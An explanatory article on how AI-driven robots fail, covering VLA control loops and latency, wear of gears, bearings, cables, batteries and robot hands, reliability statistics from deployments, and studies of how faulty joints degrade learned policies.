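# Robots run by AI models: wear, hardware faults, malware and attacks

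## What an AI-driven robot is made of and how it can go wrong

An AI-driven robot is a machine whose movements come from a trained model rather than a fixed program. A conventional factory arm repeats motions that an engineer programmed in advance, even after someone has moved the workpiece. An AI-driven arm computes its movements from camera images, so it can often handle objects and rooms that nobody described to it beforehand. Researchers use the term "embodied AI" for any AI system that senses the physical world and acts on it through a machine, such as a robot arm, humanoid, drone or self-driving car. An AI-driven robot's gears wear and its motors break, as in other machines. Its computers can also make errors and become infected with malware, and an attacker can mislead its model with a doctored image or a sentence.

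A robot arm on a kitchen counter can show how these problems cause wrong motion. Someone asks it to put a cup on a shelf. Each joint has an actuator (the motor, gears and electronics that move it) and an encoder (a sensor that measures its angle). One camera overlooks the counter and another is mounted on the wrist above the gripper.

### One control cycle

The arm runs on a learned policy, a trained model that turns what the robot senses into movement commands. Much current work concerns one kind, the vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written instruction and outputs robot movements. The term came into use in 2023 with Google's RT-2. *Vision-Language-Action Models* (Kadam and Parsa, 2026) describes the usual method, in which builders take a model already trained on images and text from the web and train it further on robot data until it outputs actions. The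 model learns the word "cup" and what cups look like from the web data, then learns from the robot data how to connect them to movement.

A cycle begins with an observation, which Kadam and Parsa write as o = [I, ℓ, q], where I is the camera images, ℓ the instruction and q the robot's own state, here the joint angles. The VLA uses this to compute a short run of future actions, called a "chunk", A = [a₁, …, a_H]. For the cup, each action might be a target angle for every joint plus how far to open the gripper. Xu, Tan and colleagues (2026) timed 18 open VLAs in *VLA-HWBench* and found that the chunk length H ranged from 5 to 50 actions.

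Robots often throw away the end of a chunk and compute a new one. π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence, predicts 50 actions at a time. When it runs at 50 actions a second, it performs 25 of them and then computes a new chunk, so it uses a new image of the scene every half second. In *Physical AI*, Gao, Gautam and colleagues (2026) calculate how old the image behind each action is. If the model needs 100 milliseconds to compute and the robot performs an action every 20 milliseconds, the first action is based on an image 100 milliseconds old, the second on one 120 milliseconds old, and the twenty-fifth on one 580 milliseconds old. If someone nudges the cup during that time, the arm keeps moving towards where the cup was.

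The chunk then travels to the motors through middleware, the software that passes messages between programs. Many robots use the Robot Operating System (ROS) for this, together with a messaging standard called the Data Distribution Service (DDS). One program publishes target angles on a named channel, and the program that runs the motor controllers listens on that channel. Sending messages this way adds its own delay, which varies from message to message.

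At each joint a controller then turns the target into torque, the twisting force of the motor. Gao and colleagues give a standard form:

torque = K × (target angle − measured angle) + B × (target speed − measured speed) + f

K is a stiffness, B is a damping that keeps the joint from overshooting, and f is an allowance for gravity, friction or load. The first term acts like a spring that pulls the joint towards its target. With a stiffness of 100 newton-metres per radian, a joint that lags by 0.05 radians (about three degrees) is pulled with 5 newton-metres of torque. If the rim of the cup catches under the shelf, the joint stops while the targets keep advancing, so the gap widens and the torque climbs. This is why stiff position control can press dangerously hard on whatever is in the way. The formula also uses the *measured* angle and includes no check that the measurement is correct. If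 the encoder reads three degrees high, the controller stops the joint three degrees short of its target and registers no error.

The joints move, the cameras and encoders report the new state of affairs, and the cycle starts again.

### What runs slowly, what runs fast, and what runs elsewhere

A VLA alone may be enough to put a cup on a shelf. For a longer job, such as clearing a counter, builders often add a planner, a language model that breaks the job into steps. Google's *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a planner that sends each step to a VLA and works on the next one while the robot is still moving.

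It needs that head start because planners are slow. The planning pipeline in *Bridging Task Planning and Execution for Language-Conditioned Bimanual Manipulation* (2026), built for a two-armed robot, took 41.9 seconds with Google's Gemini Robotics-ER 1.6 and 91.4 seconds with OpenAI's o3. Single queries are faster but still slow. In *LocalNav* (2026), 475 queries to the cloud model Gemini 3.1 Pro averaged 10.86 seconds each.

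VLAs fall in between. On the Jetson AGX Thor, a computer made for robots, Xu and colleagues measured between 77 milliseconds and 6.3 seconds per call. Only 10 of the 19 configurations they tried could supply 20 actions a second, the rate of the simulator they used for comparison. Those runs left out optional speed-ups, which made one model, π0.5, about seven times faster, so the figures reflect the software as released more than any hard limit.

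The motor loop runs orders of magnitude faster than the planner. *Introducing Helix 02*, the company Figure's account of the model in its own humanoid, describes a robot that reasons slowly about scenes and language, sets joint targets 200 times a second, and sends actuator commands 1,000 times a second. A loop running at that last rate completes about ten thousand cycles during a ten-second planner query. The planner is therefore too slow to catch a slipping cup. The motor loop might catch it, but it has no way to check whether the target it tracks is sensible.

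How quickly a model must respond largely determines whether it can run off the robot. A planner that takes ten seconds loses little by running in a distant data centre. The VLA can also benefit from running off the robot. *Efficient Vision-Language-Action Management and Serving for Robot Factories* (2026) reports up to about three times lower latency from a powerful server on the local wireless network than from the robot's own computer, and cites a reduction in battery life of up to about 45% when the model runs on board. Some designs split the model between the robot and the cloud. The 2025 version of Google's Gemini Robotics kept its large backbone in the cloud and a small decoder on the robot. Together they took about 250 milliseconds from end to end but still commanded the arm 50 times a second. *Latency-Tolerant Cloud-Edge Collaborative Vision-Language-Action Models via Emergent Representational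 Specialization* (2026) takes this approach further by having the part on the robot combine its current camera view with the cloud's most recent output, without waiting for a new one.

A robot that relies on a network connection has one more thing that can fail. *Gemini Robotics 2 brings whole body intelligence to robots* (Parada, 2026) presents a separate VLA for robots that have to work without a connection. In any design, the motor loop and the emergency stop belong on the robot, because an arm holding a cup over someone's head must be able to stop when the network is down.

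### Four layers

*From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a survey of safety in embodied AI, sorts all these components into four layers. The table applies this scheme to the arm on the counter, with one accident and one attack for each layer.

| Layer | What it holds in the arm | An accident there | An attack there |
|---|---|---|---|
| Physical interaction | Cameras, encoders, motors, gears, power supply | Worn gear teeth leave free play in the shoulder joint | A laser plants a false surface in the depth sensor's reading |
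| System and middleware | Operating system, drivers, ROS and DDS | A message with new targets arrives late | An intruder's program sends targets of its own |
| Algorithm and decision | The VLA, the planner, motion planning and control | The model misplaces the cup's handle | The model takes text on a label for an instruction |
| Cloud and data | Training data, updates, remote servers | An update assumes a different gripper | Someone slips doctored recordings into the training data |

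Feng and colleagues acknowledge that other divisions are possible and that their layers are logical, so they need not match separate physical components. Their central observation is that errors seldom stay in the layer where they began, and the scheme is useful because it makes it easy to follow an error from one layer to another.

Suppose the wrist camera has worked loose and points a centimetre to the left, which is a fault in the physical layer. The VLA receives the shifted image and computes a chunk that would be correct if the shelf were where it appears to be. The middleware delivers the chunk intact, the motors follow it precisely, and the robot sets the cup down half over the edge. An engineer who tested the model, the messages and the motors separately would find nothing wrong with any of them.

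### Faults and failures, safety and security

The loose camera is a fault, meaning a defect in a part, and the falling cup marks a failure, the point at which the robot no longer does what it is required to do. A fault can exist for months before it causes a failure. For example, feedback may compensate for a slightly loose joint until a heavier cup or a narrower shelf leaves too little margin for error.

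A robot can also fail when none of its parts are defective. Gao and colleagues give the example of a gripper that closes without securing a cup. The robot's estimate of the cup's position may have been out of date, the grasp may have been wrong for the cup's shape, or the motion may have come too late. The missed grasp looks much the same in all three cases, so an observer can't identify the cause just by seeing it.

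Causes also differ by intent. Feng and colleagues report that safety traditionally deals with accidental faults and hazards, while security deals with deliberate attacks. They illustrate the overlap with a laser range sensor, which measures distance by timing the reflection of its own light. An attacker can make the sensor detect an object that isn't there by firing well-timed pulses into it, and a stray reflection can do the same by chance.

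On the kitchen arm, either a fault or an attack could make the front of the shelf appear ten centimetres closer than it is. The VLA would receive the same false distance in both cases and compute the same chunk of actions, so the gripper would open before it reached the shelf. The movement alone would not show whether the cause was accidental or deliberate.

Feng and colleagues fold both ideas into one broad definition of safety, which covers faults, attacks, unusual surroundings and model errors. That suits a survey of consequences, but the older distinction between accidental and deliberate causes is still useful to anyone repairing the robot, because the two need different fixes. For example, a shade over a shiny shelf will stop the reflection but do little against someone attacking the robot with a laser.

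### Why a wrong movement costs more than a wrong sentence

When a chatbot that only writes text gives a bad answer, it does no damage until somebody acts on it, and the reader can ignore it or ask again. A robot usually cannot undo a physical error such as dropping a cup. Feng and colleagues therefore make recovery a separate requirement, meaning that a robot needs some way to deal with the situation after the error. Momentum makes this worse, since a moving arm may do damage before the next correction arrives.

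Chatbot filters are little help in keeping robots safe because they check for harmful language. The instruction "put the cup on the shelf" contains none, even when the cup is full of boiling water and the shelf is above a child.

The other difference is that each movement changes the scene the model receives as its next input. If the gripper knocks the cup over, the next image shows a cup on its side, perhaps with a hand in front of it. A policy trained mostly on successful attempts has had few examples of how to continue from there, so its next action is more likely to be wrong too.

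One result that Gao and colleagues collected shows how much the loop can magnify errors. A shortcut skipped 90% of the image data at each step and used earlier shortened computations to choose what to skip. On a simulated benchmark, success fell from 100% to 68% when the model replaced the skipped data with old data, and to 31% when it did not replace it. The error checks that the researchers tried on the model's actions did not flag the problem.

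The other result comes from real robots running OpenVLA, an open model. Storing the model's numbers in 4 bits instead of 16 barely changed its success rate (71.9% against 71.3%), but storing them in 8 bits, which is more precise than 4, cut it to 58.1%. OpenVLA's developers attribute the drop to delay, because the 8-bit version ran more slowly and the scene had changed by the time its actions reached the arm. If they are right, delay alone caused about 13 more failures per 100 attempts, without any hardware fault or attack.

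Worn parts also affect the same loop. Feng and colleagues list component wear and actuator backlash (free play between gears, which grows as the teeth wear) among the causes of bad sensing and control, along with tampered commands and altered firmware, the built-in software that runs a device's hardware. However, they exclude the mechanical reliability of robots from their scope. They compare two dozen earlier surveys on seven kinds of coverage, from sensors and actuators to benchmarks, with no separate category for mechanical wear. Research on gear life and research on attacks against robots seem to overlap only rarely, although worn teeth in a shoulder joint can make a robot put the cup down in the same wrong place as an intruder's commands would.

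## How robot parts wear out and how their failures are counted

A robot's parts wear out at very different rates. A bearing in a slow joint may outlast the robot, while the hand on the same arm may need replacing after a month or two of factory work.

### Gears and bearings

Electric motors work best at high speed, but a joint must turn slowly and with a lot of force, so most robots put a gear between the two. Many arms and humanoids use a strain-wave gear, which fits a large speed reduction into a small space. A thin, flexible steel cup with teeth on its outer face sits inside a rigid ring with teeth on its inner face. The motor turns an oval plug inside the cup, and the plug presses the cup's teeth into the ring at two opposite points. If the cup has 200 teeth and the ring has 202, each turn of the motor shifts the cup by two teeth, so a hundred motor turns produce one turn of the joint.

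A new strain-wave gear has almost no backlash because many teeth are in contact at once, but its cup bends constantly as the motor turns. The oval has two high points, so each motor turn bends every part of the rim twice. A joint that swings 90 degrees and back uses 50 motor turns, which bend the cup 100 times, and 10,000 such swings bend it a million times. Makers choose the steel and the load limits so that the cup can survive this, but a collision can exceed those limits and start a crack or make the teeth skip. Over time, the teeth also rub, the grease ages and the backlash increases.

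The length of the arm magnifies that play. With 0.1 degrees of backlash in the shoulder, a hand 70 centimetres away can move about 1.2 millimetres while the motor stands still, and one degree would allow 12 millimetres. An encoder on the motor side of the gear can't detect this movement, so the controller may reach its target angle while the hand is out of position. An encoder on the far side of the gear measures the true angle, but the controller may then drive the joint back and forth across the gap, which looks like a tremor. Robots with both encoders can compare the two readings. On other robots, a technician can reverse the motor slowly and measure how far it turns before the joint follows.

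Some legged robots instead combine a strong motor with a small gear reduction. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do Humanoid Robots Still Struggle With the Small Stuff?* (2026), Sangbae Kim of MIT, who pioneered these actuators, says that a robot with conventional motors breaks whenever it carries out a learned policy imperfectly. Kim's actuators move with an impact. Their motor current also tracks the force at the joint closely enough to replace a separate force sensor. Wear probably makes this force measurement less reliable, because a joint with more friction needs more current to move, and the robot could mistake the extra current for something pushing against it.

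For bearings, engineers have a standard formula. It gives the L₁₀ life, the number of turns that 90% of a large batch will complete before metal fatigue starts to break flakes off the rolling surfaces:

L₁₀ = (C/P)^p million revolutions

P is the load on the bearing. C is the maker's published load rating, the load at which L₁₀ would be one million revolutions. The exponent p is 3 for ball bearings and 10/3 for roller bearings. The life in hours is L₁₀ in millions of revolutions, multiplied by 1,000,000 and divided by 60 times the speed in revolutions per minute.

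A ball bearing on the motor side of a gear has an L₁₀ life of 1,000 million turns if it carries a tenth of its rated load C. At an average of 1,000 turns a minute, that is about 16,700 hours. Doubling the load divides the life by eight, to about 2,100 hours. Because life is inversely proportional to the cube of the load, even short periods of heavy work shorten it considerably. If the bearing makes nine-tenths of its turns under the normal load and one-tenth under three times that load, its life falls to 28% of what it would be under the normal load alone.

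This makes the formula hard to apply to a robot that runs on a learned policy, because the engineer who picks the bearing doesn't know which movements the policy will produce or what people will ask the robot to lift. HBK (2026) argues that constantly changing loads undermine the assumptions behind standard durability models. HBK offers no data and has an obvious interest in the claim because it sells durability testing, but the arithmetic supports it.

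The formula also assumes a clean, well-greased bearing. On the slow side of the gear, at 10 turns a minute, the same bearing would have a rated life of over a million hours, but dirt or lost grease would ruin it long before then. Small back-and-forth movements are especially bad because they squeeze grease out of the contact without rolling it back in. Technicians usually notice the damage through noise or vibration, or because the motor needs more current to move the joint.

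### Cables, motors and batteries

Every cable that crosses a joint bends when the joint moves. Repeated bending hardens the copper strands until they snap one by one, and it cracks the insulation. In connectors, vibration rubs the contacts together until an oxide layer builds up between them. These faults often come and go. The ends of a broken strand may touch when the elbow is straight and separate when it bends, so an encoder reading vanishes for a few milliseconds in certain poses but the robot works normally on the test bench. A count of corrupted or missing messages, logged with the arm's pose, is often the best evidence of such a fault.

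Heat is the main cause of damage to motors. The heat in a motor's windings rises with the square of the current, and torque is roughly proportional to current, so holding twice the weight produces about four times the heat even if the arm never moves. An old rule of thumb is that every extra 10 °C halves the life of the winding insulation. Enough heat also permanently weakens the magnets. To prevent this damage, the controller cuts the current when a motor gets too hot, and the arm sags or falls behind its targets until the motor cools.

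Hands have the worst heat problem because they have so little room. Barrientos's *Xiaomi’s Sweating Robot Hand Tackles One of Robotics’ Biggest Heat Challenges* describes a hand for Xiaomi's CyberOne humanoid that cools itself by evaporating half a millilitre of water a minute. According to the account on BestHub, one motor assembly can draw over 100 watts and turn more than 30 of them into heat, while evaporation removes about 10. The remaining heat has to escape through the hand's surface, or the motors have to pause.

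A battery also ages with use. Side reactions in lithium-ion cells gradually consume the lithium that carries the charge, so the robot runs for less time on each charge. The cells' internal resistance rises too, so the voltage drops further when the motors draw a heavy current. An old battery can therefore cut out mid-lift while the gauge still shows charge. Logging how far the voltage falls under a known load reveals the problem early.

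According to McKinsey's *Humanoid robots*, most humanoid robots run for two to four hours per charge, so a ten-hour working day takes 2.5 to 5 full charges. Assuming a battery can take 1,000 full charges before falling to 80% of its original capacity, it would reach that point after 200 to 400 working days.

### Cameras and force sensors

Sensors also drift out of calibration. A knock or a loose screw, like the one on the kitchen arm's wrist, can shift a camera, and heat can move its lens.

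Most force sensors use thin resistive strips, glued to a small piece of metal, to measure how much the metal bends. The glue creeps over the years, temperature changes the reading, and a hard collision can leave the metal permanently bent. Any of these can shift the sensor's zero point, so a wrist sensor might read 2 newtons when the hand touches nothing. A robot that should press on a surface with 5 newtons would then press with 3 or 7, depending on the direction of the error.

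Both kinds of drift are fairly easy to check for. When the arm hangs free, a force sensor should read zero after allowing for the weight of the hand. To check a camera, the robot can move its gripper to a known position and compare that with where the gripper appears in the image. Without these checks, an operator may notice only that the robot has become clumsier.

### Hands

According to figures published by makers and customers, hands wear out faster than any other part of a robot. In many hands, motors in the palm or forearm move the finger joints by pulling cords called tendons. A tendon frays where it bends around a pulley, and it stretches under load. Once it is slack, the finger closes less for the same turn of the motor, and the object slips. Sensors in the finger joints can detect this as a growing gap between the joint's position and the motor's. BestHub reports that in early trials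 of the Xiaomi hand, tendons, springs and sleeves broke before 10,000 repetitions, even in simple operations. After repeated redesign, the hand lasted 150,000 repetitions.

*人形机器人的寿命短板* (彭, 2026), an article for the Chinese business outlet Yicai, quotes Dong Qinpeng, who leads research on embodied-AI robots at Geek+, a warehouse-robot maker that buys and uses robot hands. Dong says a robot in a warehouse grips something 8,000 to 10,000 times a day, while hands from the leading makers last only 300,000 to 500,000 grips. At that rate, a hand would last 30 to 62 days. Dong was talking about simple hands with few joints, and expects more complex ones to wear out sooner.

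Dong has a product to promote, a robot with a three-fingered hand that Geek+ recently released. Dong presents it as a compromise between a two-fingered gripper, which is durable but can't pick up enough kinds of goods, and a five-fingered hand, which breaks. But others in the industry give similar figures. 杨 (2026), in *十几万元的灵巧手寿命最多几个月 业界如何打破不耐用“魔咒”？*, quotes Zhang Zhengtao, chairman of the hand maker Zhongke Huisi, who says a hand with many joints and touch sensors lasts from a few weeks to two or three months in continuous factory work. Such a hand costs from over 100,000 yuan to several hundred thousand. Zhang's company is also selling a remedy, a hand whose tendons a technician can replace in three minutes.

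The Yicai article also shows that a lifetime figure means little unless the load is given. A manager at another robot company, speaking under a pseudonym, said that hands from the supplier Inspire Robots broke after lifting 5-kilogram objects about 50 times. The manager was fairly forgiving because a pair cost under 10,000 yuan. Inspire replied that the case was extreme and unrepresentative, and that its hands had survived up to a million cycles in tests under load. Both accounts could be true, since an unusually heavy load, an awkward grip or a bad batch could explain the difference, but neither side published enough detail to tell.

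Honda reports that its own hand completed 450,000 cycles under various fingertip loads, including 24,000 in which it lifted a 5-kilogram weight. *DexRobot Showcases Humanoid Dexterous Hand With 22 Degrees of Freedom* gives the maker's figure of more than 300,000 test cycles for a tendon-driven hand, but not the load. The table converts these figures to whole days at the pace Dong described. It treats one test cycle as one grip, which overstates how long a hand would last if the work is harder than the test.

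| Hand | Who gives the figure | Grips or cycles | Days at 8,000–10,000 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading simple hands | Geek+ | 300,000–500,000 | 30–62 |
| Inspire Robots, 5 kg lifts | A customer | About 50 | Less than one |
| Inspire Robots, loaded test | The maker | Up to 1,000,000 | 100–125 |
| Honda, mixed loads | The maker | 450,000 | 45–56 |
| Xiaomi CyberOne | Press reports | 150,000 | 15–18 |
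| DexRobot, load not given | The maker | Over 300,000 | 30–37 |

AgiBot's maintenance manual for its OmniHand robotic hands, *OmniHand 灵动款 2025 灵巧手&OmniHand 专业款 2025 灵巧手 维护手册* (2026), gives a limited warranty of six months. It also forbids using the hands on objects that are too heavy, hot, sharp, rough or corrosive, which would rule out much factory work.

A robot hand can be very capable when new and still break within six weeks. Some roboticists reject the idea that hardware is what limits robots. Russ Tedrake of MIT told Quanta Magazine that anyone who blames the hardware is "making excuses", because a person can do a great deal with today's robots by remote control. That is a good argument about what robots can do, but it doesn't address how long their parts last.

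### Counting failures

A lifetime in grips suits a hand, but a whole robot has many parts that fail at different times, and someone usually repairs it and puts it back to work. Engineers then use the mean time between failures (MTBF), the operating hours divided by the number of failures. A robot that breaks down five times in 1,000 hours has an MTBF of 200 hours. Availability adds the time that repairs take:

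availability = MTBF / (MTBF + mean repair time)

Suppose a tendon breaks every 100 working hours on average. Availability is 99.95% if a technician can replace the tendon in three minutes, but 58% if the hand has to go back to its maker for three days. Zhang's quick-change tendon could therefore be worth a lot to a factory even if it breaks as often as any other.

The first systematic counts of mobile robot failures showed poor reliability. Carlson and Murphy (2003), in *Reliability Analysis of Mobile Robots*, studied two years of failures in 13 robots of seven models and found an average MTBF of 8 hours and availability below 50%. By the formula above, the average repair must have taken more than 8 hours. For robots in the field, the vehicle accounted for 42% of failures and the control system for 29%. Carlson, Murphy and Nelson (2004), in *Follow-up analysis of mobile robot failures*, gave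 an MTBF range of 6 to 20 hours for robots in urban search and rescue and military use. Carlson and Murphy (2005), in *How UGVs physically fail in the field*, combined ten studies covering 15 models, including one study of the rescue work at the World Trade Center.

Those robots were ground vehicles used in rubble and on military exercises, so their numbers are a poor baseline for a humanoid on a smooth factory floor. They are more useful as an example of how to report failures. The Carnegie Mellon report *Towards a Predictive Model of Mobile Robot Reliability* states that reliability engineers already had the methods for this work but that designers of mobile robots hardly used them. It also extended mean time to failure to include the effect of operating conditions, which is sensible because one hand can last for 50 lifts or a million depending on those conditions.

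### Why a short trial misses wear

An MTBF leaves out whether failures become more common as a machine ages. The Weibull distribution includes this. It gives the probability that a part is still working after t hours:

R(t) = exp(−(t/η)^β)

The characteristic life η (eta) is the time by which about 63% of parts have failed. The shape parameter β (beta) describes how the risk of failure changes with age. When β is below 1, the risk falls over time, because badly made parts fail early and leave the better ones in service. When β is 1, an old part is as likely to fail in the next hour as a new one. When β is above 1, the risk rises with age, as it does when parts wear out.

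Consider an invented robot with 30 independent joints, each with η = 20,000 hours, that stops when any joint fails. The chance that all 30 survive is the single-joint probability multiplied by itself 30 times:

R_robot(t) = exp(−30 × (t/20,000)^β)

With β = 1, a robot's chance of running 1,250 hours without a failure is exp(−1.875), or about 15%. With β = 3, it is about 99%, but the chance of running 10,000 hours without a failure is about 2%. A joint with β = 3 is 64 times as likely to fail in its 10,000th hour as in its 1,250th.

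Joints with β = 3 have a shorter average life than joints with β = 1 (about 17,900 hours against 20,000), but the robot runs much longer on average before its first breakdown (about 5,750 hours against about 670). A buyer who saw only the average joint life on a data sheet might therefore prefer β = 1. The chance of a failure also rises with the number of parts. If a robot had 30 bearings and they had all run for their L₁₀ life, the chance that none had failed would be 0.9³⁰, or about 4%.

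One fall can damage several joints, so their failures are not independent, and a knee carries more load than a neck. Better assumptions would change the percentages, but a 1,250-hour trial would still be far too short to reveal parts that wear out at 10,000 hours. The trial isn't very strong evidence about random failures either. If the failure rate is constant, 1,250 hours without a failure show with 95% confidence only that the MTBF is above about 420 hours.

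### What robot companies have published

The 1,250 hours in the example match a real deployment. Figure AI's *F.02 Contributed to the Production of 30,000 Cars at BMW* describes 11 months of work with the company's second humanoid, Figure 02, at BMW's plant in Spartanburg, South Carolina. The robot took sheet-metal parts from racks and put them on a welding fixture, with two seconds to place each one within 5 millimetres of its target. It worked ten-hour shifts from Monday to Friday. Figure reports that it ran for more than 1,250 hours and loaded more than 90,000 parts.

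The forearm failed more often than any other hardware. Figure attributes this to heat and the need to fit three directions of wrist movement into a tight space. A circuit board in the forearm passed messages between the main computer and the wrist actuators. In the next model, Figure 03, the company removed that board and the cables that flexed with the wrist, and connected each wrist motor controller directly to the main computer. The redesign suggests that wiring or connections caused the failures, though Figure doesn't specify what broke.

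Figure also does not publish the number of failures, describing them only as "minimal". That could mean one failure (a mean time between failures of 1,250 hours) or ten (125 hours). Figure had set targets of an 84-second cycle, correct placement in more than 99% of cycles per shift, and no human interventions. Assembly Magazine pointed out that Figure did not share data on how well the robots met these targets.

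The number of robots is also unclear. In February 2025, Figure's chief executive, Brett Adcock, described a "fleet" at work for BMW. In April, Fortune (2025) reported a BMW spokesperson as saying that a single robot was working during production hours. If several robots shared the 1,250 hours, each ran for less time and had less wear than that total suggests. However, the BMW Group has published its own favourable account and plans to use Figure 03 in logistics at the same plant, so breakdowns were evidently not bad enough to deter it.

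Hours also overstate how much work the robot's hands did. Each cycle involved three parts, so 90,000 parts make 30,000 cycles, which would take 700 hours at the target pace. If each part took one grip, the whole deployment equals 9 to 11 days of work at the pace Dong gave for a warehouse. At one grip per tote (a plastic storage bin), the milestone in Agility Robotics' *Digit Moves Over 100,000 Totes in Commercial Deployment* equals less than two weeks at the same pace.

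Companies can speed up ageing by running a machine without breaks. 이 (2026), in *9일째 러닝머신 걷는 로봇…560km·120만 걸음 돌파*, reports that a Figure 03 walked on a treadmill for nine days straight, covering about 560 kilometres in 1.2 million steps. Figure 02 took about as many steps in its whole time at BMW. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Un robot humanoïde parcourt 1,2 million de pas* (2026), Adcock wanted to push the robot until it broke and find faults that short demonstrations miss. This is a good test of wear in the legs, but it put no strain on the battery, because the robot was on a power cable, and walking does little to wear out the hands.

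Other recent figures measure success at a task more than the condition of the machine. IIoT World's *Humanoid Robots in Manufacturing* reports that AgiBot's G2 robot ran for 140 hours (less than six days) without a break on an electronics production line, with a 99.9% success rate. AgiBot partner Yao Maoqing told Yicai that before this run, the team had arrived at the factory confident, then found and fixed dozens of problems with software, hardware, communications and the surrounding equipment.

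Agility's humanoid, Digit, has the largest total, with more than 65,000 operating hours across nine customer sites (Crowe, 2026, *Agility Robotics reports $1.8M revenue ahead of humanoid SPAC*). The article doesn't give the number of failures. In its revenue estimates, the company assumes that each robot lasts five years, which would be 13,000 hours at ten hours a day, five days a week.

Whether 65,000 hours support such an assumption depends on how many robots shared them. Suppose the joints behave like the invented ones above, with β = 3. If 65 robots had each run for 1,000 hours, the fleet would have about a one-in-five chance of a single joint failure. Thirteen robots running for 5,000 hours each would reach the same total, but with about six joint failures. Fewer than one robot in a thousand would reach 13,000 hours on its original joints.

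An operator could get around that by replacing joints on a schedule, and Agility's monthly fee already includes maintenance. But scheduled replacement pays off only when β is above 1. If joints fail at random, a new joint is as likely to fail tomorrow as the one it replaced, so replacing it early wastes money. To tell which case applies, the operator needs to know how old each joint was when it failed, but neither Figure nor Agility has published those ages.

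## What a worn or jammed joint does to a learned policy

A worn joint can make a robot unreliable long before anything breaks. A policy learns its commands from examples recorded on a particular body, where each command produced a certain amount of motion. Wear changes that amount, so the same commands move the arm to a different position.

### Commanded and actual motion

A robot arm usually moves less than its commands specify. Friction, gravity and the limited stiffness of the controller hold the joints back, so a command to move the hand 10 millimetres might move it only 7. A person recording training data by remote control compensates by pushing the control a little further. The recordings therefore pair an image of a cup 7 millimetres away with a command to move 10, and a model trained on them learns to compensate for that arm's shortfall as it learns the task.

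Suppose friction then grows until the same command moves the hand only 4 millimetres. The hand stops short of the cup, and the camera shows a gap that was rare or absent at that stage of the recordings. The policy may close the gripper anyway. *CLIFT* (2026) describes failures of this kind in π0.5, Physical Intelligence's successor to π0. On real hardware, π0.5 continued its usual motions whether or not it had grasped or moved the object.

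In *SPACE*, Lee, Jeon and colleagues (2026) compared two Franka Research 3 arms, one built in 2022 and the other in 2024, running the same controller with the same settings. When the researchers replayed commands on the arm that had recorded them, the hand deviated from the original path by an average of 6.3 millimetres. On the other arm, the average error was 32.6 millimetres. A version of π0.5 trained on 50 demonstrations from the first arm lifted a box onto a desk in 98% of attempts on that arm, but in only 18% on the second. The researchers suggest wear, manufacturing variation and details such as cable tension as causes. Their test can't show how much of the difference was due to wear.

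They also changed how a single arm responded to commands. Raising the controller's stiffness by 50% cut success from 98% to 0%, because the hand overshot the box. Halving the stiffness cut success to 25%. When they increased the box's weight from 90 to 530 grams, the arm gripped it but never lifted it. A small program that kept relearning the relation between command and motion brought success back to 84% on the second arm and to at least 92% in the other tests.

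### One faulty joint

Jo, Kwon and colleagues (2026) published the most detailed study of joint faults in VLAs, *Uncovering Vulnerability of Vision-Language-Action Models under Joint-Level Physical Faults*. They tested π0.5 and OpenVLA-OFT, a faster retrained version of OpenVLA, on a simulated Franka Panda arm. The tasks came from LIBERO, a standard set of simulated tasks such as moving a bowl onto a plate. Both models performed eight actions before computing new ones, as OpenVLA-OFT did in *Fine-Tuning Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025).

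The researchers gave the arm one of three faults:

- a locked joint, which did not move at all
- a reduced range, which let the joint move through only 5% or 3% of its normal range
- added friction, at 150, 200 or 300 times the simulator's normal value

The study included 2,000 attempts for each combination of joint and fault, 50 at each of 40 tasks. Without a fault, π0.5 succeeded in 96.6% of attempts and OpenVLA-OFT in 95.8%. With one joint locked, their success rates averaged 48.4% and 42.3% over the seven joints. The table gives the results for π0.5, with joints numbered from 0 at the base, as in the study.

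| Faulty joint | Locked | 5% of range | Friction × 150 | Friction × 300 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (turns the whole arm) | 57% | 86% | 69% | 61% |
| 1 (shoulder, raises and lowers the arm) | 0% | 0% | 64% | 34% |
| 2 (twists the upper arm) | 38% | 82% | 47% | 44% |
| 3 (elbow) | 5% | 12% | 10% | 6% |
| 4 (twists the forearm) | 85% | 87% | 85% | 84% |
| 5 (bends the wrist) | 87% | 92% | 88% | 89% |
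| 6 (turns the gripper) | 67% | 71% | 67% | 68% |
| Average | 48% | 61% | 61% | 55% |

To explain why some joints matter more than others, Jo and colleagues multiply the share of a joint's range used in healthy runs by how far the gripper moves when that joint turns by a given angle. A turn at the shoulder moves the gripper much further than the same turn at the wrist. This measure accounts for the gripper's position but not which way it faces. That probably explains why locking joint 6, which hardly changes the gripper's position, still causes a drop of about 30 percentage points.

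With joint 1 locked, the arm can hardly raise or lower its hand, and Jo and colleagues consider many of the tasks infeasible. However, the Panda has seven joints, one more than it needs to put the gripper at a given position and angle, so a locked joint doesn't necessarily make a task impossible. In *CAPABLE*, Khoshnazar, Dehghani Tezerjani and colleagues (2026) added a trained corrector to OpenVLA-OFT and reached 56% on eight LIBERO tasks with joint 1 locked. At least some of the zeros therefore seem to be failures of the policy.

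### Friction without a jam

An arm with added friction can in principle still reach every position, yet the friction cut π0.5's average success rate to between 55% and 61%. Jo and colleagues conclude that physical impossibility can't explain all the failures. The best evidence is joint 1, which at 150 times normal friction still moved well enough for π0.5 to succeed in 64% of attempts, but that was a third fewer successes than on a healthy arm.

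The torque formula for the kitchen arm suggests how friction can do so much damage. At the same stiffness, a shoulder joint that needs 5 newton-metres to overcome friction won't start moving until the command would move the hand about 3.5 centimetres. In LIBERO, these two models output small movements relative to the hand's current position. If the joint doesn't move, the next command starts from the same place and may again be too small, so the torque never builds up.

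The figures fit this explanation. At 300 times normal friction, every joint except joint 1 gave a result within seven percentage points of its locked result. For joints 4, 5 and 6, even the lowest friction setting gave almost the same result as a lock. The simulated friction was probably strong enough to hold some joints nearly still, so the results may apply more to joints that are close to seizing than to mild wear. Smaller amounts of friction can also do harm. When Khoshnazar and colleagues added 1, 3 and 5 newton-metres of friction to joint 2, OpenVLA-OFT averaged 41% on 28 tasks, compared with 91% on a healthy arm.

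Jo and colleagues also tested whether a policy recovers when the fault goes away. They locked a joint for a set number of steps, then released it and let the policy continue on a healthy arm. The longer the joint had been locked, the less often the policy finished the task. The arm may have drifted into positions that were missing from the training data. It could also have knocked objects out of place while it was faulty, making recovery harder.

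### Noise training and geometric correction

Training with disturbed commands did not help π0.5 cope with a locked joint or friction. Jo and colleagues trained it with RobustVLA, a method that disturbs a model's actions, images and instructions. Its average with a locked joint was 47.5%, slightly below the 48.4% of ordinary π0.5, and its results with friction were also a little worse.

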